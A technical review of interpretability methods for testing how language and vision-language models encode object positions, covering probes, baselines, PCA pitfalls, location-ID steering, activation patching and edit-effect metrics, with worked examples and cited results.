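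Song and colleagues applied a screen of this kind to single questions. They kept a pair only if the model favoured the correct answer in both runs and the margins in the two runs differed by at least 0.25, which removes near-ties. Such a screen can remove many scenes. On synthetic scenes described in text, Qwen3-8B answered correctly both before and after two objects swapped places in 68% of cases, Mistral-Nemo in 52% and Mistral-7B in 19%. Requiring six correct answers for each description would usually remove more.

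The stricter screen is also harder to pass by luck. A model that picks "left" or "right" at random, with equal probability, has a 1 in 4 chance of answering a given question correctly in both descriptions, and a 1 in 256 chance of doing so for all four left-right questions in the table.

The drawback is selection bias. The remaining scenes are easy for the model, and a result from them may not extend to the rest. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of correctly answered pairs describes how the models reach correct judgements, and they leave the explanation of individual errors to later work. Suppose a model uses encoded positions in simple scenes and crude rules in crowded ones. The screen would keep mostly simple scenes, so the model would seem to use positions more widely than it does. The screen can also make the model seem to use positions less widely than it does, if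 the easy scenes are the ones that a crude rule can handle.

Reporting how many scenes of each type failed the screen makes the bias visible. It's also worth running the edit on the excluded scenes and comparing the results with the model's own answers to the rewritten descriptions, including the wrong answers. If the edit reproduced the wrong answers, that would be strong evidence, because steering towards the correct words would not produce them.

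### Scoring by whole scene

A scene should count as a success only if all six answers match the target. Averaging over questions gives too much credit to edits that never produce the target configuration. In the constructed example, the edit that moved the cup only past the book would average 83% if it behaved the same way in every scene, and an edit with no effect would average 33%. Both score 0% under whole-scene scoring.

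The stricter standard lowers the figures for good edits too. If each of the six answers is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right in

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53,$$

or 53% of scenes. Errors are rarely independent, and the true figure depends on how they cluster. If the errors always fall in the same scenes, 90% of scenes are fully correct. If no scene ever contains more than one error, the errors spread over 60% of the scenes and only 40% are fully correct. One can't recover the whole-scene score from the average, so experimenters have to report it separately. In Song and colleagues' text-only tests, Qwen3-8B answered 86% of single questions correctly and got both questions in a reversed pair right 72% of the time, close to the 74% that independence would predict. Models that tend to repeat one answer fall much further below that prediction.

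The answers to individual questions are still worth publishing, because the pattern of errors helps identify what went wrong. A failure only on the cup and the lamp suggests that the edit was too small, while failures on the reversed question and on the objects that did not move suggest output-word steering. Pan and colleagues found that pass rates and partial-credit scores could rank models differently. Falcon3-10B passed 54% of the tasks about updating a scene after an event, but only 6% of the events it listed were correct.

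The answers to six questions about one scene are not independent, because the answer about the book relative to the cup ought to follow from the answer about the cup relative to the book. A test with 100 scenes and six questions about each should therefore calculate its error bars from 100 observations. For the same reason, Song and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their main results on photographs by resampling whole families of linked scenes rather than single questions.

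## Finding where the model encodes object positions

To move the cup in the constructed example, an experimenter needs to know which direction in the activations corresponds to "further right". Researchers estimate this direction from the model's activations on many scenes with known object positions. They either train a linear probe to predict the positions and look for a small subspace in its weights, or average the activations for many different objects at the same position to find what those activations have in common. Both methods can return directions that have little to do with position, even when the scores and plots look good.

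### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher runs the model on $n$ described scenes and saves one activation vector from each, for example at the last word of the description in layer 16. The vectors form the rows of a matrix $A$, and the known positions form the rows of a matrix $Y$. The probe is the set of weights $W$ that brings $AW$ as close as possible to $Y$:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2$$

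Each column of $\hat W$ is a direction in the activations, such as the one for left to right or near to far. Tehenan and colleagues applied this formula to activations from the last token before the full stop. Their probes predicted relations instead of coordinates, so each of their directions stands for a relation such as "above".

If there are fewer scenes than numbers in an activation vector, many different choices of $W$ fit the training scenes exactly, and the same would be true if the positions were random. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed Llama-2 for the latitude and longitude of named places and added a penalty on large weights:

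$$\hat W = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives smaller weights. They chose $\lambda$ by leaving out one training example at a time and predicting it from the others. The usual score is $R^2$ on new examples, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

The direction a probe uses to read an object's position can differ from the direction in which the activations change when the object moves. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(p + s, s)$, where $p$ is a cup's position and $s$ is an unrelated quantity, such as sentence length. Subtracting the second number from the first gives $p$ exactly, so the probe's direction is $(1, -1)$. But moving the cup one unit to the right changes the activation by $(1, 0)$. An edit of $(0.5, -0.5)$, along the probe's direction, would raise the probe's reading by one unit but also lower $s$ by half a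 unit. Subtracting the average activation for cups on the left from the average for cups on the right gives a vector along $(1, 0)$, as long as $s$ has the same average in both groups. Tehenan and colleagues treat the probe's direction as roughly proportional to such a difference of averages, which is safe only if the unrelated variation is about equally large in every direction.

### Checking what the probe has learned

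A probe can score 100% on sentences like "The cup is above the table" just by detecting the word "above". To check for this, researchers can train the probe on such sentences and test it on "The table is below the cup", which describes the same arrangement. A probe that reads the cup's position should still place the cup above the table, while one that detects the word will output "below".

A more general check is to train the same kind of predictor on the text alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the text-only score the floor, and measures how much of the remaining range the probe covers:

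$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, a probe score of 0.6 is only 20% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

Garg applied this to Gurnee and Tegmark's results. Counts of short letter sequences in the names were enough to predict coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The Llama-2 probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between these baselines and a perfect score of 1. For places in New York City, the baseline was 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter one, so they provide no good evidence of a map of the city. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used a different text-only baseline,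 word vectors that stay the same in every sentence. These predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. The language models did considerably better, but mostly by putting places in the right country.

If a test uses described scenes, the experimenter can assign positions at random so that the objects' names don't help predict them. The baseline accuracy then depends on how well the direction words and the order of mention predict the positions, and it can be very high if every scene follows one template.

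In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a task a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict a random label fixed for each word in the vocabulary, which a probe can only get right by memorising the labels.

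| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it was much better at memorising arbitrary labels. Selectivity can affect the choice of layer too. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

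The spatial equivalent is to give each object a fixed random position, regardless of where the scene places it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a task like this is too unlike the real one, because the best strategy is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for any new word. Memorising the positions assigned to objects in the training scenes doesn't help if the test scenes contain only new objects.

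Another baseline keeps the real positions but shuffles them between scenes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a stricter version for probes on chains of reasoning, shuffling labels only among states at the same place in the chain. The control probe could therefore still use that place to predict the labels. For described scenes, one could shuffle positions only among the objects that the texts mention first, then among those they mention second, and so on. If the real probe does better than this control, it is using information beyond the order of mention.

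A low probe score can also be misleading. Suppose the activations for the cup contain only its position relative to the plate, $x_{\text{cup}} - x_{\text{plate}}$, and that the two positions are independent and have equal variance. A linear probe for this difference would get an $R^2$ of 1, while a linear probe for $x_{\text{cup}}$ would get 0.5. A researcher who ran only the second probe could wrongly conclude that the model has a noisy record of the cup's absolute position.

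In Garg's analysis of Othello-GPT, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, below the baseline of 0.80 that Garg got from a record of who placed each disc. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe scored 0.99. A non-linear probe for black and white also beat the baseline, but a more powerful probe is more likely to learn the task itself instead of showing what the model encodes, as Hewitt and Liang found. It therefore makes sense to try relative labels before a non-linear probe.

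### How principal components can flatter the geometry

Tehenan and colleagues' probes gave one vector for each of six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. If the model encodes space along three axes, these vectors should lie near a three-dimensional subspace, with "above" opposite "below". To find the subspace, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average $\bar w$ from each vector $w_k$ and finds the direction along which the remainders vary most:

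$$c_1 = \arg\max_{\|c\|=1} \sum_k \big(c \cdot (w_k - \bar w)\big)^2$$

Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Keeping three components discards everything outside the subspace they span.

The trouble is that PCA may discard exactly the part that made the vectors differ from opposites. Let $u = (3, 4, 0)$ stand for "above" and $v = (-3, 0, 4)$ for "below". If they were exact opposites, $u$ would point the same way as $-v$ and the cosine between them would be 1. Instead it is

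$$\frac{u \cdot (-v)}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{9}{5 \times 5} = 0.36,$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees. The average of $u$ and $v$ is $(0, 2, 2)$, and subtracting it leaves $(3, 2, -2)$ and $(-3, -2, 2)$. These lie on a single line, which is the first principal component, and along that line the two vectors are exact opposites. This would happen with any two different vectors, because their average is always halfway between them.

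With six vectors and three components, the result is no longer forced, but PCA still favours it. Suppose the two vectors in each pair are

$$a_k = g\,e_k + s\,f_k \quad\text{and}\quad b_k = -g\,e_k + s\,f_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the direction in which they differ, $f_k$ is the direction they share, and all six of these directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The cosine between $a_k$ and $-b_k$ is $(g^2 - s^2)/(g^2 + s^2)$, or about 0.38 if $g = 3$ and $s = 2$. The sum of squares that PCA maximises is $2g^2 = 18$ along each $e_k$ and at most $2s^2 = 8$ along any combination of the shared directions. PCA therefore keeps the three $e_k$ and drops the shared parts, so all three pairs become perfect opposites.

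In this arrangement, the same thing happens whenever $g$ is larger than $s$, so a cosine of 0.01 before PCA would also become 1. If $s$ is larger, PCA keeps some of the shared parts, and not all of the pairs become opposites.

Removing what the vectors share is reasonable, because "above" and "below" are both vertical relations and the shared part may encode just that. But if the method tends to produce opposites, finding opposites in its results is weak evidence that the model itself encodes the relations as opposites. Researchers should also report the cosines in the original activations, as Tehenan and colleagues did for Llama 3.2.

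A component that explains a lot of variance may not encode position. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), one component explained 92.2% of the variance at layer 12, but it was almost perfectly correlated with the length of the activation vectors. After every vector was scaled to the same length, the first component explained only 26.1%. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that two components cleanly separated true from false sentences about cities that followed a template. With more varied claims, the two groups overlapped because differences in wording accounted for most of the variance. For the same reason, components that separate object positions in sentences like "The cup is above the table" could fail to separate them in ordinary prose.

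### Averaging over objects

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used averages instead of a probe in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*. They studied vision-language models, which take images and text. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, and the model processes these together with the question's tokens. If the question mentions a dog, the activations at the word "dog" encode what kind of thing it is and may also encode where this dog is in the picture.

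To separate the two, Kang and colleagues placed objects on a 4 by 4 grid. Let $\phi_o(i,j)$ be the activation at the word for object $o$ when the object is in column $i$ and row $j$. Averaging over the 16 positions gives the part that belongs to the object wherever it is:

$$\bar\phi_o = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i,j}\phi_o(i,j)$$

Subtracting this from each activation, and then averaging over $N$ objects, gives the part that belongs to the position:

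$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\big[\phi_o(i,j) - \bar\phi_o\big]$$

Kang and colleagues call $\Delta(i,j)$ a spatial ID, and Song and colleagues call it a location ID. Suppose the activations for "dog" are $(7, 1)$ when the dog is on the left and $(9, 1)$ when it is on the right, and those for "mug" are $(2, 5)$ and $(4, 5)$. The averages are $(8, 1)$ for "dog" and $(3, 5)$ for "mug". Subtracting each word's average leaves $(-1, 0)$ for the left and $(1, 0)$ for the right for both words.

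The horizontal direction $h$ is the average difference between a location ID and those further left in the same row:

$$h = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{j}\sum_{i_1 > i_2}\big[\Delta(i_1,j) - \Delta(i_2,j)\big]$$

Each of the four rows has six pairs of columns, which makes 24 pairs in total. Swapping the roles of rows and columns gives the vertical direction $v$. The columns in a pair are 1.67 steps apart on average, so adding $h$ moves an object by about 1.67 columns if the IDs are evenly spaced.

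Kang and colleagues extracted location IDs from 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They placed 90 pairs of objects, at four sizes, in every arrangement on 16 squares, which makes $90 \times 4 \times 16 \times 15 = 86{,}400$ images. All images of the same pair came with the same question, so wording cannot explain the differences in their activations. A text-only study can't keep the wording fixed while the positions change.

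The researchers looked for the relevant layers by running a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, and replacing some activations from the first run with those from the second. Replacing the activations for the image patches changed the answer in early layers, and replacing those for the text changed it in later ones. Replacing only those for the object words changed it only in a narrow band of middle layers. In those layers, the location IDs formed a rough 4 by 4 grid when plotted along $h$ and $v$. The axes were derived from the same IDs, which makes the grid look somewhat clearer than it is, but the two axes explained about half of the variance or more in the checks the researchers report. Extracting the IDs with the question "Is there an x or y in the image?", which contains no direction words, gave similar results. In some models $h$ and $v$ were strongly correlated, so an edit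 meant to move an object sideways would also move it up or down.

The grid is consistent with the models encoding either absolute or relative positions. In these images, the second object could be on any of the other 15 squares, so when the first object was in the left-hand column, the second was to its right on average. A model that encoded only the position of one object relative to the other would therefore also produce a grid. A better test would move one object, keep the other still, and check whether the activations for the stationary object change.

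### Steering on real photographs

Kang and colleagues then used the location IDs from the synthetic images to change answers about real photographs. At the word for an object, they added the ID for one side of the picture and subtracted the ID for the mirrored position, to push the model away from its original answer. They counted a reversal if the correct answer and its opposite swapped ranks in probability. Across the 11 models, the median reversal rate for left-right beliefs was about 64%, compared with 29.5% for random noise of the same size.

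This is good evidence that the directions affect the models' answers and are not specific to the synthetic images. But the edits were very large. After trying several scales, the researchers made each ID five times as long as the word's own activation. The high rate for noise suggests that vectors this large disrupt the model whatever their direction. The researchers also picked the three layers where the IDs had the greatest effect and measured noise in the same layers, which biases the comparison somewhat in favour of the IDs.

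Moving an object's ID away from the second object made "far" more probable and "near" less probable. Moving it between two other objects made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the object was between them. Steering the model toward the output word "right" could explain a switch from "left" to "right", but these other results are hard to explain that way. The encoded positions also help explain mistakes. In LLaVA 1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, the positions along $h$ and $v$ were more likely to contradict the true arrangement when the model answered wrongly. Adding the correct IDs raised accuracy on synthetic images by 13.4% in LLaVA, but only by about 1% in Llama.

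*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) reports smaller effects with similar directions in ten vision-language models, which were asked which quarter of the picture an object was in. At the best layer, the edit produced the intended answer more often than random vectors of the same size, by 9 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 33 in Janus-Pro-7B. Directions for the wrong axis had almost no effect. Edits in the earliest layers also had almost no effect, although the directions were already available there. Wang and Xu did not separately measure how well a probe could decode positions in those layers, but their results suggest that the layer where a position is easiest to read may be a poor place to edit it.

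Kang and colleagues also found that LLaVA 1.5 7B confuses depth with height. Using the location ID for a higher position made "above" more probable and "below" less probable, as intended, but it also made "front" more probable and "behind" less probable. The paper is inconsistent about which depth word lies near "above" in the activations, so the evidence that the model confuses depth with height is stronger than the evidence for which depth word it associates with "above". Testing only height would have made the edit look purely vertical. Even when scenes are labelled with three coordinates, the model may not have a separate direction for each one.

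All of these models see images, so we can't assume the results hold for text-only models. In Kang and colleagues' explanation of location IDs, each image patch comes with an encoding of its position, and attention copies this encoding to the word for the object. In the three models they checked, a linear map from these encodings accounted for at least 85% of the variance in the location IDs. A text-only model's position encodings only track where words are in the text, so it would have to work out the objects' positions from the sentences. Kang and colleagues' explanation may be incomplete, since they found similar IDs for time in video models that receive timing information as text, but those models still see the frames. Song and colleagues tested text-only models and extracted location IDs from written descriptions too.

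## Editing a position and measuring the change in predictions

An experimenter who has found the direction for "further right" must decide how to change the activations, at which token, in which layer and by how much. The same direction can look strong or weak depending on these choices. When Wang and Xu added spatial vectors to InternVL3-8B, a model that takes images and text, the vectors beat random ones by 11.2 percentage points at the object's word in layer 12, and by 45.5 points at the last token before the answer in layer 20.

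### Steering, replacement and patching

Steering adds a vector to the activation $h$ at the chosen token and layer. With location IDs, the formula is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\mathrm{ID}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{ID}_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. At $\alpha = 1$, the edit adds the average difference between objects at the new position and objects at the old one.

Another option is to replace only the part of the activation that lies inside the spatial subspace. Let the columns of $U$ be directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span the subspace. The part of $h$ inside it is $UU^\top h$, and the edit is

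$$h \leftarrow h - UU^\top h + UU^\top h',$$

where $h'$ is the activation at the matching token when the model reads the rewritten description.

Steering and replacement give different results when the model's original encoding is unusual. Suppose the reading is normally +3 for cups on the right and −3 for cups on the left, but in this scene the model encodes the cup at +1. Steering subtracts 6, which leaves the cup at −5. Replacement gives it the reading from the rewritten description, which is probably near −3.

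Replacement does worse than steering if the direction also carries unrelated information. Take the activation $(p + s, s)$ from the probe example, and suppose later layers compute the cup's position $p$ by subtracting the second number from the first. If the original activation is $(5, 2)$ and the one from the rewritten description is $(1, 4)$, the cup should move from 3 to −3. Copying only the first number gives $(1, 2)$, from which later layers compute −1. Steering gives $(-1, 2)$, from which they compute the correct position, −3. This error disappears if the two descriptions differ only in position.

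Activation patching replaces the whole activation with $h'$, so it needs no estimate of the subspace. If this doesn't change the predictions, a smaller edit at the same token and layer is unlikely to change them. However, a successful patch doesn't show that the encoded position caused the change, because the patch can replace other information too. In the example of the cup, book and lamp, the cup comes first in the original description and last in the rewritten one, so the patch may also change the encoded order of mention, which Zhou's experiments showed can change an answer. In the earliest layers, where an activation still mostly encodes the word itself, patching the objects' names can have the same effect as changing the words in the description. Whole-activation patches are therefore useful for finding promising tokens and layers, where the subspace can then be tested.

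### Which token to edit

The experimenter can edit the token for "cup" in the description, the one in the question, or the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. If a name has several tokens, the experimenter also has to choose among them. Kang and colleagues used the last token of a word, such as "ometer" in "thermometer", while Song and colleagues edited every token of an object's name.

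A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the activations in the description are the same whatever question follows. Editing the position in those activations comes closest to changing the scene, because one edit can affect the answers to many questions. But the edit has to be made before information about the old position has reached later tokens, and other tokens in the description may also encode that position.

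The experimenter can instead edit the activations at the object's name in the question, since the model can copy the object's position there from the description. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) patched activations between images and their mirror images in Qwen3-VL-4B, and found that answers about spatial relations depended mainly on the question's tokens in 98% of synthetic cases and 91% of natural ones. The disadvantage is that the experimenter has to repeat the edit for every question instead of changing the scene once for all of them.

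An edit at the last token is the hardest to interpret. The model scores each possible next word by comparing its stored vector $e$ with the final activation there. Leaving aside a rescaling step, adding a vector $v$ in the last layer changes the margin by

$$\Delta m = (e_{\text{right}} - e_{\text{left}}) \cdot v.$$

Any $v$ that points more towards "right" than "left" will raise the margin, even if it is unrelated to position. Tehenan and colleagues edited the last token in Llama 3.2, so their result shows little more than that the answer changed.

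The model scores the answer from the activation at the last token, so an edit at "cup" can change the answer only if attention in later layers carries something from "cup" to the last token. A change in the answer is therefore evidence that the model's later computation used the edited information. That information could still be the word "right" instead of a position, if later layers simply copy it, so the experiment still needs controls.

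Edits at the last token can be more informative in earlier layers if the question is well chosen. In one experiment in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Qwen2-VL-7B had to name the colour of a square in a row of three, given its direction from another square. The experimenters replaced the last token's activation with one from a run with different colours and a different direction. Up to layer 19, this had no effect. In layers 20 to 22, the model chose the position that was correct in the other run, but named the colour at that position in its own picture. From layer 23 on, it named the other run's colour. The result in layers 20 to 22 means that the replacement activation carried a position in the row, which the model then used to look up a colour.

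The experimenters could see this only because a place and a colour lead to different answers. If the answer to a question is "left" or "right", the relation and the answer are nearly the same, so asking which object is leftmost would be better for an edit at the last token.

### Which layer, and how strong an edit

An edit at an early layer may fail because later layers can read the old position from the description again and restore it. Editing "cup" also can't change the answer once the model has copied the position to the last token, so researchers usually try every layer. When Wang and Xu edited the word for the object, the effects generally peaked between layers 8 and 16 in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and between layers 20 and 32 in larger ones.

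Trying an edit at every layer and reporting the largest effect tends to overstate the effect. Suppose the edit does nothing at any of 32 layers, and each measured effect has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the largest measured effect would still be about 0.10 on average. The bias is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have correlated errors, but the experimenter should still choose the layer on one set of scenes and measure the effect on another.

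The same goes for strength, though it has a natural value of $\alpha = 1$, which moves a cup from −3 to +3. At $\alpha = 5$, steering moves the cup to +27, far outside the range of the scenes used to derive the location IDs. Wang and Xu tried strengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the effect grew with each increase. They chose 5 for the object's word and 10 for the last token.

A strong edit may work for a legitimate reason. Suppose later layers average the cup's position over five tokens, all reading −3. Moving one of them to +27 brings the average to

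$$\frac{4 \times (-3) + 27}{5} = 3,$$

which is exactly the intended position. But the same edit could also work by disrupting the model, and the flipped answer wouldn't tell us which had happened. Editing all five tokens at $\alpha = 1$ would give the same average without the extreme value. If the experimenter does need a larger strength, the results at $\alpha = 1$ are still worth reporting.

### The edit effect

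To compare the edit with a change to the text, divide the change in margin from the edit by the change from rewriting the description:

$$\text{edit effect} = \frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{rewritten}} - m_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose the margin for "right" over "left" is −2 with the original description, +3 with the rewritten one and +1 after the edit. The edit effect is

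$$\frac{1 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6.$$

The edit flips the answer from "left" to "right", but it moves the margin between the two words only 60% as far as rewriting the description does, so the edit effect is 0.6. In terms of probability, "right" is about 2.7 times as likely as "left" after the edit and about 20 times as likely after the rewrite. An edit effect of 0 means the margin didn't change, and 1 means the edit moved it as far as the rewrite did. A negative value means the margin moved the wrong way, and a value above 1 means the edit moved it further than the rewrite did.

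A count of flipped answers leaves out most of this information, because the effect needed for a flip depends on the starting margin. With margins of −2 and +3, the effect must exceed 0.4 to flip the answer. The threshold is 0.1 for margins of −1 and +9, and 0.9 for margins of −9 and +1. One model can therefore have a higher flip rate than another only because it was less confident in its original answers.

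A flip rate can also miss a real effect. When Wang and Xu told InternVL3-8B to think step by step, their edit at the object's word flipped no more answers than random vectors did, but it raised the intended answer's score by 0.42 more than the random vectors did. Part of the problem was that the first token after such a prompt normally begins an explanation. In three models, including this one, Wang and Xu found the point where the model gave its answer, and the edit raised the intended answer's score there too. The margin therefore has to be measured at the token where the model answers.

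The ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Suppose the edit changes the margin by 3 in one scene and 0.5 in another, while rewriting the text changes it by 5 and 0.25. The ratios are 0.6 and 2, with a mean of 1.3. Dividing the total change from the edits by the total change from rewriting gives $3.5/5.25 \approx 0.67$, which is a better summary of the two scenes. Song and colleagues use the mean of the separate ratios as a secondary measure of patching, but they require a gap of at least 0.25 between the two margins, which excludes the worst cases.

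For questions whose answers should stay the same, such as where the book is relative to the lamp, the denominator may be close to zero, so the experimenter should compare the edited margin directly with the margin for the rewritten description. When the ratio is stable, its spread across scenes still matters, because effects of 0 and 2 in two scenes average to 1, the same as if the edit had worked perfectly in both.

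### Accuracy on single questions and on pairs

Song and colleagues published the most relevant edits for text. They first tested each of ten vision-language models with an image and, separately, with a written description plus a blank white image. They also gave the description to the text-only language models that underlie these systems. They used synthetic scenes of two or three coloured shapes and photographs of everyday objects.

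Each question asked where a *target* object was relative to a *reference* object. The table shows how often the text-only models answered single questions about synthetic scenes correctly, and how often they got both questions right in pairs with reversed roles or swapped locations:

| Language model | Single questions | Pairs with reversed roles | Pairs with swapped locations |
|---|---|---|---|
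| Vicuna 7B and 13B | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.9% | 24.8% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 75.6% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 72.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.4% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

The two Vicuna models nearly always answered "left" or "above", which is why they got no pairs right. Mistral-7B did worse than both on single questions but better on pairs, so ranking the models by single-question accuracy alone would put them in the wrong order.

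All ten vision-language models did best with images, and five made no mistakes on the synthetic ones. Photographs were harder. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 89% of single questions about them correctly, but only 81% of the pairs with reversed roles and 78% of the pairs with swapped locations. Models trained on images also usually did better on written scenes. Pixtral-12B answered 90% of questions about synthetic descriptions correctly, compared with 76% for Mistral-Nemo, its underlying language model.

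### From the description to the question to the answer

For the edits, Song and colleagues used three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B) and the language models underlying them. They ran each model on a scene and on the same scene with the two objects swapped. Then they copied activations from the original run into the swapped run, one layer and one group of tokens at a time, and counted how often the model gave its original answer.

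In early to middle layers, patching the description or image restored the answer. In middle layers, patching the objects' names in the question had the most effect, and in late layers, patching the last token did. Among the description's tokens, patching the objects' names had the strongest effect, restoring at most about 95% of answers in the vision-language models and 73% in the text-only ones.

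When the researchers instead reversed the roles in the question, patching the description had almost no effect. This is expected because the description was the same in both runs and came before the question. The change in predictions came from patching the objects' names in the question and, later, the last token.

This progression is consistent with the question's tokens collecting positions from the description and the last token then using them. To test the first step, Song and colleagues patched activations from the swapped scene into the original run and measured the difference between the positions encoded at the two objects' names in the question, in later layers. The difference moved towards its value in the swapped scene, and some answers flipped. The table gives the flip rates, averaged over all layers.

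| Patched tokens | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| Image tokens in the objects' rows or columns | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| Objects' names in the description, vision-language model | 17.7% | 24.3% | 13.7% |
| Objects' names in the description, language model only | 20.0% | 15.6% | 10.3% |

The flip rates were 10% to 20% for text-only input and 51% to 69% for images, but this difference alone doesn't show that positions matter less in text-only models. The image patch replaced the whole picture, while the text patch replaced only the objects' names. With the narrower image patch, images had a higher flip rate than text-only input in just one of the three models. The averages also include layers where the patch comes too late to work, so the patch could have a large effect in a few layers even when the average is low.

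### Swapping the objects' location IDs

The steering experiment is a fairer comparison, because it edits the same words in every condition. At the objects' names in the question, Song and colleagues gave each object the other's position. If the target was on the left and the reference on the right, they added

$$\alpha\,(\mathrm{ID}_{\text{right}} - \mathrm{ID}_{\text{left}}) \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha\,(\mathrm{ID}_{\text{left}} - \mathrm{ID}_{\text{right}})$$

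to the activations for the target and the reference respectively. At the best layer, the model switched to the answer for the swapped scene this often:

| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Text, vision-language model | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Text, language model only | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

The switches were concentrated in middle layers. Random vectors of the same length, location IDs from shuffled labels, and vectors at right angles to the spatial axis all had much weaker effects. So the text-only models seem to use the encoded positions, though less dependably than the models with images. Some of the gap could come from less accurate location IDs or more confident starting answers, because the flip rate doesn't adjust for either.

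The two vectors in the edit are exact opposites, which also makes output-word steering a less likely explanation. If each location ID only contained a signal for its own direction word, and the last token attended equally to both names, the signals would cancel. They might not cancel completely if the model attends more to the target.

The flip rate in the steering results doesn't show how close the edited margins came to the margins for a rewritten description. The edit also changes only the words in one question, so it can't show that the model would give consistent answers about the whole scene.

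### A separate direction for the objects' roles

Since reversing the roles reverses the answer, the model has to represent which object is the target as well as where the two objects are.

Song and colleagues looked for this information by comparing the activations for the same object in both roles. They averaged the difference over many objects and over two wordings of the question:

$$d_{\text{role}} = \text{average of } \big(h_{\text{as target}} - h_{\text{as reference}}\big).$$

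The wordings named the objects in opposite orders so that order of mention would not explain the difference. On new examples, the differences pointed in nearly the same direction as the average.

Subtracting $d_{\text{role}}$ from the target and adding it to the reference lowered the margin for the correct answer more than random vectors of the same length did. The margin fell most when the edit was made in early to middle layers, and it fell further as the edit's strength increased from 0.5 to 1.5.

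The opposite edit, which strengthens the roles stated in the question, made the models more consistent. Song and colleagues chose the edit's layer and strength using synthetic scenes, then used the same settings on a set of photographs and their written descriptions. The share of correct pairs with reversed roles rose in all nine combinations of model and input, and eight of the nine confidence intervals excluded zero. With written descriptions, Pixtral improved from 58% to 66%, and Mistral-Nemo from 50% to 59%. But on synthetic scenes with three objects, Qwen3-8B became slightly worse on every measure.

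An edit meant to change an object's position could therefore flip the answer by changing the object's role instead. One check is to measure how much of the position vector lies along $d_{\text{role}}$. Another is to move the cup further left when it is already left of the book. The answer should stay "left", but an edit that reversed the roles would change it to "right".

### Where position enters an image model

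All of the edits so far change activations that the experimenter has to interpret. With images, the experimenter can edit position directly, because the vision encoder gives each patch of the picture a code for its row and column. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mirrored only the column codes, without moving any pixels. In an image $W$ patches wide, the patch in column $w$ received the code for column $W - 1 - w$.

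The model's answer after the edit was compared with its answer to a picture that had actually been flipped, which serves the same purpose as a rewritten description. On 383 left-right questions, the two answers agreed 93.2% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% in InternVL3-2B. Without the edit, they agreed between 6% and 20% of the time.

The language model inside each system also assigns position numbers to the image tokens. Mirroring those numbers changed at most 2.8% of the left-right answers that the model had got right for both the original and the flipped image. This is weak evidence about Qwen2.5-VL, because the edit barely altered its internal calculations. The edit altered InternVL3-2B's calculations much more but still changed few answers. Reversing the order of the image tokens also had little effect.

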